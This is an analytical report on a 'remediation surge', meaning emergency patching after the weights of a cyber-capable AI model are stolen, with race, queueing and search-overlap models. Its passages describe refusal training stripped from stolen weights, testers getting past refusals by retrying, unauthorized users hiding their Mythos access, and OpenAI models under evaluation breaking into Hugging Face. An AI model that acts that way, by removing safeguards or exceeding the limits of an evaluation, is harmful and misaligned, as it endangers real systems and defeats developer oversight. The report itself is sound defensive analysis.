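# Emergency patching after the theft of a cyber-capable AI model

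## What would be stolen, and what defenders would try to do

Some AI models have become good at finding vulnerabilities (mistakes in software or its configuration that let someone do what they should not be able to do) and at writing exploits, the working code or steps that make use of a vulnerability. If a thief copies such a model from an AI company, the company still has the original. Under the emergency patching proposal, defenders would immediately use the original to search the most important software for flaws the thief is likely to find, and would get fixes onto machines before the thief can use those flaws. This report calls this effort a remediation surge, meaning a time-limited, coordinated effort to find many flaws, fix them and install the fixes, started by a specific event.

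Claude Mythos Preview is a concrete example of a cyber-capable model. Anthropic, a US AI company, launched it in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme named Project Glasswing. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* attributes the restriction to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in AI cyber capability its testers have seen.

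### What the thief gets

A model's weights are the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model without paying for training, which is the expensive part. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief with the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). The architecture is the structure that the numbers fit into, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

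A thief would probably gain more from escaping the company's controls than from the money saved. An ordinary customer sends text to the company's computers and gets text back, so the company can log the requests, filter them, ban the customer or switch the model off. Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide in June 2026 after a US export order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. It could not have done that to a copy on somebody else's machines. AISI makes the same argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download. It says that monitoring, misuse filters and bans all depend on controlling access, so a developer who gives up control of the weights permanently loses those tools. The argument also applies to theft, because it depends only on who controls the computers.

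One safeguard would remain in stolen weights: the training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI says this refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of its testers' requests, they got past the refusals by trying the same task a few more times. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of possible motives, Banerjee expects thieves to retrain a stolen model until its safeguards are gone. AISI's evidence comes from models that their makers chose to publish, and refusal training in a closed model might be harder to remove. But a thief could make unlimited attempts in private.

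### What the thief still needs

The thief would need computers to run the stolen model, and the cost looks affordable. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, costs about $85 at the list price of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so a thousand attempts would cost $85,000. That is what the seller charges to run the models on its own hardware, and a thief running a bigger model on improvised servers might pay several times as much. A shortage of computers would probably limit the thief more than the cost. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia has the chips to compete with OpenAI in selling access to a model. Searching code for flaws takes far less hardware than serving the public, but the thief could still probably search less software in a week than the model's owner could.

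The thief also needs skilled operators. One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert some 20 hours. The simulated network has no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so a good score is weak evidence that the model could succeed against a defended network. Against a real target, the thief would want operators who can stay unnoticed. He would also want to know which products and versions the target runs and which of its machines face the internet, since an exploit is useless to him if no target he cares about uses the software.

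These needs would hold back a small criminal group the most, but such a group is not the most likely thief. RAND's scale for protecting model weights has five security levels. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI stood at or just below level 3, a claim Reuters could not verify. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), covering the same story, reports that defences at that level may work against criminals but fall short against highly skilled, government-backed hackers. Such hackers already have operators, computers and lists of targets.

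### Stolen access and imitation

Several kinds of incident called theft don't involve taking the model's weights. In the best-known case, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and kept using it regularly, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with a guess about the model's online location. Fortune (2026) traces the guess to knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web reported that the members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

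Nobody has reported that the group used the model for hacking. The group built simple websites with it, and Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says this was to avoid attracting Anthropic's notice. Bloomberg's source also said the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the vendor's environment. On 23 April Fortune reported that the group still had access.

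This was unauthorized use, and no report has suggested that anyone copied the weights. A company can shut off this kind of access once it discovers it. The criminal trade in stolen access keys works the same way on a larger scale. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Jet Night, a service that resells access to leading models for about $60 a month. Someone supplying it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. The service has also announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled the keys.

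Unauthorized use could still do lasting damage, since the intruder keeps whatever flaws he finds. But if the company logged his requests, defenders could read what he found and fix those flaws. After a theft of weights there is no such log, so defenders have to run their own search and hope for high overlap, meaning that they find a large share of the flaws the thief finds. Much of the case for a surge depends on how large that share is.

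Distillation is a way for a company to acquire some of another model's abilities without touching its weights, by training its own model on the other's outputs. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said six China-based firms had done this at scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. However, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites an OpenAI strategist and an independent AI researcher who both think distillation explains less than Washington supposes. Because a distilled model is a new model, defenders who use the original in a surge have less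 reason to expect the two to find the same flaws than they would if the weights had been stolen.

### Whether it has happened

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The cases involved a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both are older than the models that now worry defenders.

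Since then there have been close calls. Security testers from Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). In October, researchers at the company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic said the researchers saw some sales, personnel and IT data but no source code or weights, according to the summary in AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). That autumn, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked five AI companies for data on every known attempt to access their weights. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, reports that only a few cases of malicious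 actors stealing weights are publicly known.

The public record up to early December 2026 contains warnings about exposure, but no confirmed theft of the weights of a model like Mythos Preview. It is unclear how reassuring this is. RAND notes that frontier models run to terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice. But Banerjee argues that a state would face diplomatic consequences if the world learned that it had stolen a model, so it has good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic conceded in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not sufficient against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal. An undetected theft would delay the surge, which cannot begin until the owner finds out.

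### One flaw, from mistake to fix

Suppose a programmer made a mistake years ago in a free library that unpacks compressed files, and a few dozen companies have built the library into their products. Because of the mistake, a specially made file can take over any machine that opens it. The flaw is latent, meaning nobody knows about it yet. At this point, defenders in a surge can only decide where to look, and a widely reused library is a good place to start.

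If the thief finds a software flaw first, he has a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix exists. When defenders find one, someone has to triage the report by checking that the flaw is real, judging how serious it is and finding out whether it is already known. A model can produce reports much faster than people can check them, so an emergency patching effort needs reviewers at least as much as computers.

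The next step is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the library's maintainer privately and waits to publish until there is a fix or a set period runs out. That period can normally be generous, but in a surge the thief may know of the same flaw, so the period has to be short and the companies that built the library into their products need to be told at about the same time as the maintainer.

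The maintainer writes a fix and tests it, but rushing is dangerous. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, cite the faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted airports around the world. They also judge that AI has so far helped much more with finding flaws than with writing patches. In a surge, defenders can lend the maintainer engineers and test machines. They can also accept a higher risk of broken updates than usual, but someone has to be responsible for that decision.

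When the fix comes out, the flaw becomes an n-day, meaning that a fix exists but not everyone has installed it. Anyone can then compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong, so the release reveals the flaw to other attackers and to the thief, if he had missed it. During a surge, defenders might hold fixes back and release them in batches, but this would leave each flaw open a little longer.

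Finally, administrators at thousands of organisations test the update on their own systems and install it while trying to keep services running. Where they cannot install it soon, a mitigation may be enough for a while, such as switching off the affected feature or taking the device off the internet. Nobody is safer until this step, so a surge that found ten thousand flaws but stopped at triage would protect no one and would leave behind a very dangerous list.

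### The surge as a sequence

Put in order, the proposal runs like this:

1. The owner discovers the theft and works out which model the thief copied, when, and what else he took. Source code or a list of known flaws would change the plan.
2. The owner tells the government and a small group of defenders. They decide how long to keep the theft secret, since an announcement may hurry the thief.
3. The owner gives that group the original model, a large amount of computing power, and a version without the safeguards that would get in the way of security work.
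4. The group picks targets: widely shared software, devices that face the internet, systems whose failure would hurt people.
5. It runs the searches, triages the results and reports real flaws to maintainers and vendors.
6. Maintainers and vendors write, test and release fixes, in an agreed order where possible.
7. Operators install the fixes or apply mitigations, and agencies such as CISA press or order them to do so.
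8. Defenders look for intrusions that have already happened. A fix closes the hole but does not remove someone who came through it last month.

The third step is less straightforward than it looks, because defenders who got only the public version of a stolen model could well be searching with a weaker tool than the thief's. In July 2026 OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Uren, when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, their safeguards blocked the work, because it meant sending in real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines over more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

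### The nearest published ideas

Parts of this plan have already been published. In May 2025 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposed "differential access", a strategy of favouring defenders by shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities. Their report also described a "rapid response force of keystone defenders", made up of small, trusted coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which would use AI to test and patch software faster. *Beyond Glasswing*, by two current or former members of the institute, restated the idea after Anthropic had launched something similar.

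Ee and Kraprayoon also use other researchers' term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, during which society can prepare. They mainly worry that defenders will waste this time. They want governments to treat the buffer as the US treated vaccine development in 2020. Governments would give priority to the most exposed defenders, turn models into tools that a hospital or water utility can use, and send engineers to help install them. They argue that markets will be slow to do this because security vendors see little profit in small, scattered customers and AI developers lack the know-how. They acknowledge that restricting a model in the meantime delays useful products, prevents outsiders from checking the developer's claims, and divides the world into those who have the model and those who don't.

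Despite the resemblance, the trigger is different. Ee and Kraprayoon consider a new model whose owner decides who may use it. They mention theft only by distillation, as one reason the buffer will not last. RAND studied the theft of weights and named planning for harm after a theft as important, but left it outside the scope of its study. Neither work describes a surge that begins when somebody steals the weights. The difference matters because a developer can prepare for its own launch date but doesn't choose when a theft happens.

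### How theft shortens the buffer

Without a theft, the buffer ends roughly when open-weight models catch up. Ee and Kraprayoon put that lag at about eight months. AISI later estimated 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It based the newer estimate on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers this second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

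A theft replaces that lag with the time the thief takes to steal the model and get it running. If he copies a model two months after its launch and needs another month to set it up, he has it at month three, instead of waiting until between month four and month seven for a comparable model he could download. Defenders lose one to four months. If the owner takes a month to notice the theft, defenders have no time left to work before the thief begins to use what he finds. A theft in month eight would set defenders back very little, since anyone could by then download something comparable, and a surge would add little to the patching they needed to do anyway.

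That arithmetic probably understates the damage for the models that matter most. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The Decoder reported that a later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive work. If open-weight models really lag a model like Mythos by a year, a theft in its first month would give the thief its capabilities most of a year early. If the thief published the weights, everyone else would get them early too. Banerjee can imagine ideologically motivated hackers doing that but thinks a state is unlikely to.

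The worst case would be the theft of an unreleased model, which is also where Banerjee sees much of the value for a thief. Defenders outside the company would have had no early access to the model for patching, so they would start searching for vulnerabilities on the day the owner noticed the theft, perhaps weeks after the thief started.

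## Mathematical models of the race between thief and defenders

Some simple algebra shows how much a late start costs the defenders. The simplest case is one flaw on one machine.

### The race for one flaw

Count days from the moment the defenders start searching. They need D days to find the flaw. They then need F days to fix it, which covers triage, writing and testing the fix, and installing it on that machine. The thief starts H days after the defenders, where H is the head start, and needs A days to find the flaw and write a working exploit. The defenders win if

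D + F < H + A

H is negative if the thief starts first. An extra day of head start helps the defenders exactly as much as a day cut from the search or the fixing, but one of these may offer many more days to save than another. A good model might shorten D from months to hours, while F depends mostly on maintainers and administrators.

Nobody knows D and A in advance, so the usual approach is to treat them as random and to assume that a search has the same chance of success every day. Suppose both sides run the same model and each would take 30 days on average, and suppose the fix takes 60 days to reach the machine. With no head start, the thief has to go 60 days without success, and the defenders then also have to win what amounts to a coin toss. That gives them a chance of ½ × e^(−60/30), or about 7%. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

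| Head start | Chance that the defenders win |
|---|---|
| −30 days (the thief starts first) | 2.5% |
| 0 days | 7% |
| 30 days | 18% |
| 60 days | 50% |
| 90 days | 82% |

If the defenders have no head start, doubling their search speed raises their chance of winning the race only from 7% to 9%, and an instant search would raise it to 14%. Halving the fixing time, a cut of one month, raises it to 18%, more than an instant search would. The speeds are made up, and the table covers only flaws that both sides would eventually find.

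Publishing a fix starts another race, because it reveals the flaw to a thief who had missed it. If he needs R days to turn the fix into an exploit, he can attack every machine that is still unpatched after R days. This condition does not depend on H, so a longer head start does not help.

The algebra also assumes that the thief uses each exploit as soon as he has it, but a state might prefer to save them for a crisis. If other people find and fix a typical hoarded flaw with a 1% chance each week, it lasts about 100 weeks on average, and the thief can wait. If a surge raises that chance to 10%, the flaw lasts about ten weeks. A visible surge therefore gives him a reason to attack sooner, which is bad for defenders in the short run even if it shrinks his stockpile.

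*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) fits a model of this kind of race to data from studies published up to 2018. The model starts at the public disclosure of a flaw. In 78% of cases the vendor already had a fix by then, and the paper models the other 22%. Half of the machines had the fix after about 100 days. Under those assumptions, the share of machines that are unfixed and open to an existing exploit peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year.

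When they changed the inputs, removing the delay in writing fixes made little difference. Instant exploits greatly increased exposure, but installing fixes five times faster cut it a lot even when exploits were instant. The 41% does not apply to a theft, since the thief may have the flaw long before anyone discloses it. The ranking of these changes probably still applies, because a theft doesn't make administrators install fixes any faster.

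### A thousand flaws

Suppose the relevant software contains 1,000 flaws an attacker could reach. The thief finds 200 of them and the defenders find 500. If the two searches are independent, the defenders find half of the thief's flaws, or 100, so the overlap is 50%. If the defenders fix 60% of those 100 in time, the thief is left with 140 flaws.

If the overlap is 90%, the two sides have 180 flaws in common. The defenders fix 108 of them in time, and the thief keeps 92. In general he keeps

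200 × (1 − overlap × share fixed in time)

Defenders need both the overlap and the fraction fixed in time to be high, because the two multiply. If the overlap is complete and 60% of the flaws are fixed in time, the thief still has 80 flaws. If both fractions are 90%, he has 38.

The 60% comes from the limit on how many flaws the defenders can fix in time. Suppose they have found 500 flaws and have the people to fix 300. They can't see the thief's list and have no way to guess which of their finds are on it, so they fix 60% of everything they found, including 60% of the flaws in common. If they search harder and find all 1,000, they can still fix only 300. Those 300 include 30% of the thief's 200, which is 60 flaws, so he keeps 140, as before. Once the defenders have found 300 flaws, further searching gains them nothing.

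More searching could still be useful if it helped defenders decide what to fix first, for instance by showing which flaws the stolen model finds on nearly every attempt. Otherwise, they are limited by their capacity to fix flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also identifies fixing capacity as the bottleneck, especially for open-source projects. *Bugonomics* is one name for the economics of finding and fixing flaws.

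### When one way in is enough

Cutting the number of usable flaws from 200 to 92 can be a smaller improvement than it sounds for any one organisation, because a thief needs only one flaw that works there. In their model of phishing, Lohn and Jackson use the standard formula for the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that each attempt succeeds. The table applies this formula to flaws, for one target where each flaw has a 2% chance of working and another where each has a 0.2% chance.

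| Flaws the thief can use | Chance of getting in (2% each) | Chance of getting in (0.2% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 33% |
| 140 | 94% | 24% |
| 92 | 84% | 17% |
| 38 | 54% | 7% |

A large organisation with a lot of software exposed to the internet is closer to the 2% column, where the surge removes more than half of the thief's flaws but lowers his chance by only 14 percentage points. An organisation with little exposed software gets nearly the full benefit, since its risk falls almost in proportion to the number of flaws. The formula treats flaws as independent, which exaggerates the thief's chances if many of the flaws are in one product that the target doesn't use. It also treats them as equal, though one flaw in a popular remote-access product could matter more than the other 91 together.

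### Queues of unfixed flaws

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, allows a more careful treatment of defenders' capacity to fix flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models one organisation as a network of connected systems. Each system has undiscovered flaws, and new code and configuration changes keep adding more. Searchers find flaws at a rate proportional to the number still undiscovered, and AI multiplies that rate by a factor k. Discovered flaws that need action join a backlog, which staff can clear only up to a fixed rate.

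The backlog stays stable as long as flaws arrive more slowly than staff can fix them. For example, suppose a system has 100 latent flaws, searchers normally find 2% of them a week, every flaw found needs fixing, and staff can fix five a week. At normal speed, two flaws arrive each week and staff keep up. If search is 2.5 times faster (k = 2.5), five arrive and staff are at their limit. At k = 10, twenty arrive in the first week and fifteen have to wait. Faghani separates this initial shock, which fades as the latent flaws are found, from the steady pressure of newly created flaws. A surge is mostly initial shock, so the time to clear it matters more than long-run stability. At five fixes a week, clearing 100 flaws takes at least 20 weeks, however fast the search.

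Faghani adds several ways a backlog does harm. When reports arrive faster than people can triage them, dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. Attackers who use AI write exploits faster, so each flaw in the backlog is exposed for longer. An intruder in one system can move to its neighbours, more easily if they have backlogs too. A break-in spreads by itself above a threshold that depends on how strongly the systems are connected and how quickly staff contain an intrusion, and a larger backlog lowers that threshold. Together, these effects produce the paper's main result, that faster discovery without faster fixing raises risk.

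The evidence for this is a simulation of 260 systems over 70 time steps, with k between 1 and 10. Backlogs and compromise both grew with k. Faghani also tested remedies at k = 8, in a network built around a few highly connected hubs. These included doubling fixing capacity and segmentation, which means dividing a network so that an intruder cannot easily cross it. The reported risk score was lower with doubled fixing (0.66) than with segmentation (0.83), and lowest with both (0.62), although Faghani concludes that segmentation can work better than faster fixing in such networks. Faghani did not calibrate the parameters to any real organisation, and offers the results only as a check on how the model behaves.

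The claim that discovery alone makes defenders worse off also depends on an assumption that fails after a theft. In Faghani's equations, a flaw exposes a system only once defenders have found it and it enters the backlog, and the attackers' time to write an exploit also starts then. This is a reasonable approximation if attackers mostly learn about flaws from published reports. But a thief with the model finds latent flaws himself, so a flaw is available to him even if defenders haven't found it. Defenders who know of a flaw they can't fix yet may at least be able to mitigate it.

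After a theft, looking for flaws is harmful only if the defenders' list leaks, if hurried fixes reveal flaws the thief had missed, or if too many reports delay the urgent ones. The stability condition still applies, because it depends only on arrivals and staff.

Among the queue models, *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) has the best data. It uses ARVO, a collection of more than 4,000 reproducible flaws that Google's automated testing service found in open-source projects. In the model, each flaw leaves the queue when a defender fixes it or an attacker exploits it, whichever happens first. The model closely reproduced the number of open flaws when the record was split into periods, each with its own rates. Fixing times were heavy-tailed, meaning a few flaws stayed open far longer than average, and these kept the backlog high long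 after the burst of new flaws that caused it.

In the model, speeding up discovery, exploitation and fixing by the same factor can also increase the rate of successful exploits. This is partly because, if attackers win the same share of the races and there are more races, they win more often. ARVO records when people found and fixed flaws, so the good fit supports the defenders' half of the model but provides little evidence about the attackers' half.

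In the paper's replay of the ARVO data, an algorithm that shifted fixing effort over time cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% with the same total budget. Real maintainers work on separate projects and can't move between them that freely, so a surge would probably achieve a much smaller reduction. Still, the result suggests that the scheduling of fixing effort matters a good deal.

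### Attackers who multiply

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that latent flaws can be exploited, and models attackers and defenders looking for the same flaw at the same time. If defenders find flaws at rate d and attackers at rate a, the defenders find a given flaw first with probability d/(d + a), so at equal rates each side finds half of the flaws first. Defenders queue the flaws they find for fixing. Meanwhile, each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, and leaves after exploiting it. The number of attackers working on an unfixed flaw grows at a net rate equal to the rate at which each one attracts newcomers minus the rate at which each one leaves.

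The main result is that the average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the growth rate of the crowd of attackers is lower than both the defenders' discovery rate and their spare fixing rate, which is the rate at which they can fix flaws minus the rate at which new ones appear. The chance that a flaw is still open shrinks exponentially with time, at a speed set by the lower of these two defensive rates, while the crowd grows exponentially. If the crowd grows faster than the chance shrinks, a few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many attackers that the average is infinite.

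In an example from Cosandal and colleagues, the crowd of attackers grows at 0.15 per unit of time, defenders discover flaws at 0.25, and the spare fixing rate is 0.20. Attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. Then AI doubles the capabilities of both sides. The discovery rate rises to 0.50 and the spare fixing rate to 1.20, but the crowd now grows at 0.55, faster than defenders discover flaws, so the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite. This happens partly because the example doubles the rate at which attackers join but not the rate at which they leave, so the crowd's growth rate more than triples while the discovery rate only doubles.

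Cosandal and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. They checked the formulas against simulations with at least a million flaws each, which confirms the algebra but doesn't test the model against real attackers. The average can't be infinite in reality because the number of machines is finite, and it stays finite in the version of the model where attackers lose interest over time. In practice, the result means that exploitation can rise very steeply once defenders fall behind.

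The growing-crowd model is a poor fit for a state that keeps the flaws it finds secret, because it does not recruit other attackers. The model fits better if the thief publishes the weights, sells his exploits, or loses control of them, and it also fits the period after a fix has revealed a flaw to everyone. The crowd can also represent copies of the stolen AI instead of people, since a thief with spare computers can assign a hundred more copies to a flaw that works.

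On either reading, defenders still need both discovery and fixing after the theft, and here discovery protects them, contrary to Faghani's result. Cosandal and colleagues also prove that defenders with a fixed budget to divide should set the discovery rate equal to the spare fixing rate. That assumes a unit of searching uses as much of the budget as a unit of fixing. In a surge, searching requires computing power, which the model's owner has, while fixing requires engineers' time, which is much harder to buy quickly.

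### Giving defenders the model first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) contains the 2026 model closest to the situation after a theft, although it is about planned releases. The model is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and the other players respond. The leader is an AI company (the lab), which decides when a new AI model reaches defenders and when it reaches an adversary. The lab can release the AI model to both at once, give it to defenders a number of weeks early, or withhold it from both. The defenders and the adversary then compete over one to three flaws.

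Each side can try one step a week. The defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it, after which users install it gradually over nine weeks. The adversary can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the fix and work backwards from it. The probability that a step succeeds depends on the AI model in use.

Nobody can observe those probabilities directly, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate them from benchmark results for five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. They took the nine weeks from a published average of 63 days for fixing flaws in the software sector. They had no data on the costs of delay, so they tried a range of values. They calibrated their model more than Faghani or Cosandal and colleagues did, but mostly with one language model's estimates, whereas Yun and colleagues used records of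 real flaws.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the defenders' difficulties to their longer list of steps. The panel's estimates suggest that the models' changing strengths matter at least as much, since the defenders are slightly ahead with the weakest model and well behind with the strongest. The expected number of weeks for a step is one divided by its weekly probability of success, and adding these up gives each side's average time to finish. With GPT-4o on both sides, the adversary would have an exploit after about 39 weeks and the defenders would ship a fix after about 35. The figures are 14 and 15 weeks with Claude Opus 4.5, and 7 and 10 with Mythos Preview. The defenders' times don't include installing the fix.

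In the full game, when both sides had the same model, upgrading it from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defenders' losses roughly unchanged. If the defenders had Mythos Preview while the adversary still had Opus 4.6, the defenders' losses fell from 13.2 to 9.5 (one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on a fully exposed flaw). The lab's best policy was to give defenders a 24-week lead when there were two flaws and a 12-week lead when there was one. When Landolt and colleagues redrew the panel's estimates at random within their uncertainty, giving defenders some lead was still the best policy in 80–95% of draws.

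A theft ends the defenders' lead early. If the thief takes the model in week ten of a planned 24, the defenders have had only ten weeks with it, and from then on the game resembles one in which the model has been publicly released. Defenders then gain little or nothing from a strong model, because the adversary has it too. The fixes they shipped in the first ten weeks still help, which is an argument for finding and fixing flaws before any theft. A thief who steals an unreleased model may have it while most defenders still have the old one. Landolt and colleagues do not solve that case, but it is presumably worse for defenders than equal access.

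In the model, the speed of writing and testing fixes has the largest effect on how often attacks succeed. The adversary stops reverse-engineering fixes if users install them within about two weeks. Both findings look useful for a surge. The model can't show whether these results hold at a larger scale, because it has at most three flaws and each side does one thing a week. It also favors defenders by letting them watch the adversary's progress, which they probably couldn't do after a theft.

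### Few flaws or plentiful

A surge that fixes every flaw it finds might leave the thief short of flaws, or he might just find more. Specialists argued over a version of this question in 2014, when the issue was whether the US National Security Agency (NSA) should hoard flaws or report them. *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, explains that if flaws are sparse, every fix removes something an enemy could have used. If they are plentiful, the US and China will mostly find different flaws, so fixing those the US finds hardly reduces the number China can use.

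Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but still wanted the government to fix nearly all the ones it found. He reasoned that some flaws are much easier to find than others, so people tend to find the same ones at about the same time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

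The security analyst Dan Geer took the other side that August in a conference keynote, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, and later posted the passage to a mailing list in the thread *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*. He argued that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six, but undetectable if there are six thousand. He believed flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them so that vendors could fix them. He expected hold-outs to sell eventually, because automation was improving and somebody else would otherwise find the same flaw and sell it first. He said machine-written software might change his mind, but he couldn't say in which direction.

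The best evidence I know of that software flaws are plentiful is how slowly good searchers run out of them. Lohn and Jackson describe the rate of new finds as falling in proportion to t^(−α), where t is search time. If α is above 1, the search eventually stops turning up new flaws. Simple automated testing, which feeds random inputs to a program, had α between 2 and 4 and ran out of new flaws after a few months. People hunting flaws for rewards had α of about 0.4, so each doubling of search time raises the total found by roughly 50%. A model that searches as inventively as people do would keep finding new flaws for years. Lohn and Jackson note that the number of flaws must be finite, but see no sign that human searchers are close to exhausting them.

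New code also adds new flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) studies attacks on systems built around language models. It proves that defenders can eventually cover every attack on a fixed list. If the list is endless, they eventually cover any given attack, but at every moment some attack is still uncovered.

However, there is evidence that the easy flaws in a well-tested product run out. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, found that bug hunters were less likely to rediscover each other's flaws in stable releases than in development versions, even though more of them were looking at the stable releases. The proposed explanation is that people find and fix the easy flaws during development. This favors a surge that concentrates on a few important products, but two searchers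 are less likely to find the same flaws among those that remain.

I think the total number of flaws matters less here than either side of the old dispute supposed. Suppose the worked example had 10,000 reachable flaws, with the thief still finding 200 and the defenders 500. If the searches are independent, they have only 10 flaws in common, and the thief loses six when the defenders fix 60% of those. But if the defenders find 90% of the thief's flaws, he loses 108, the same as when there were 1,000 flaws in total. The argument that patching hardly helps therefore depends on independent searches as well as plentiful flaws. Independence was plausible for two rival intelligence agencies in 2014, but it is much less plausible when the thief is running a copy of the defenders' own model.

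The total number of flaws determines what happens afterwards. If there are few, the thief's next search finds little, and the defenders can eventually stop. If there are many, the thief finds new flaws to replace the ones the defenders patched, and the defenders have to keep searching and fixing for as long as the stolen model can find unpatched flaws.

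## Measurements of whether two searches find the same flaws

A patching surge after a theft depends on the defenders' copy of the model finding most of the flaws that the thief's copy finds. Identical weights make that likely but don't guarantee it, because several other factors, including chance, also affect what a search finds.

### Why two copies of one model find different flaws

A language model usually picks each token it writes at random from a weighted list of candidates, so two runs on the same code can follow different reasoning. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model on part of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He gave o3 the code around a flaw he had already found by hand, and repeated this 100 times. According to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*, o3 found the flaw in 8 of the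 100 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. With about 12,000 lines of code in the prompt, o3 found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but it also found one that nobody had reported, according to Punto Informatico's *Bug nel kernel di Linux trovato dal modello o3*.

So if a thief had found that first flaw in a single run of o3, defenders with the same weights, code and instructions would have had an 8% chance of finding it in a single run. Newer models are far better than o3 and probably find flaws like this one much more reliably. But for every model, some flaws are at the edge of what it can find, and it will find them in some runs and miss them in others.

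More runs make up for bad luck. By the same formula that gives a thief's chance of getting in when he has many flaws to try, thirty runs would find the 8% flaw 92% of the time and a 1% flaw 26% of the time. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws of the 8% kind and 1,000 of the 1% kind, and the thief makes 30 runs. He finds about 92 of the easier flaws and 260 of the harder ones, or 352 in all. The defenders' overlap with him then depends on their own budget:

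| Defenders' runs | Flaws they find | Share of the thief's 352 that they also find |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 352 | 43% |
| 100 | 734 | 73% |
| 300 | 1,051 | 96% |

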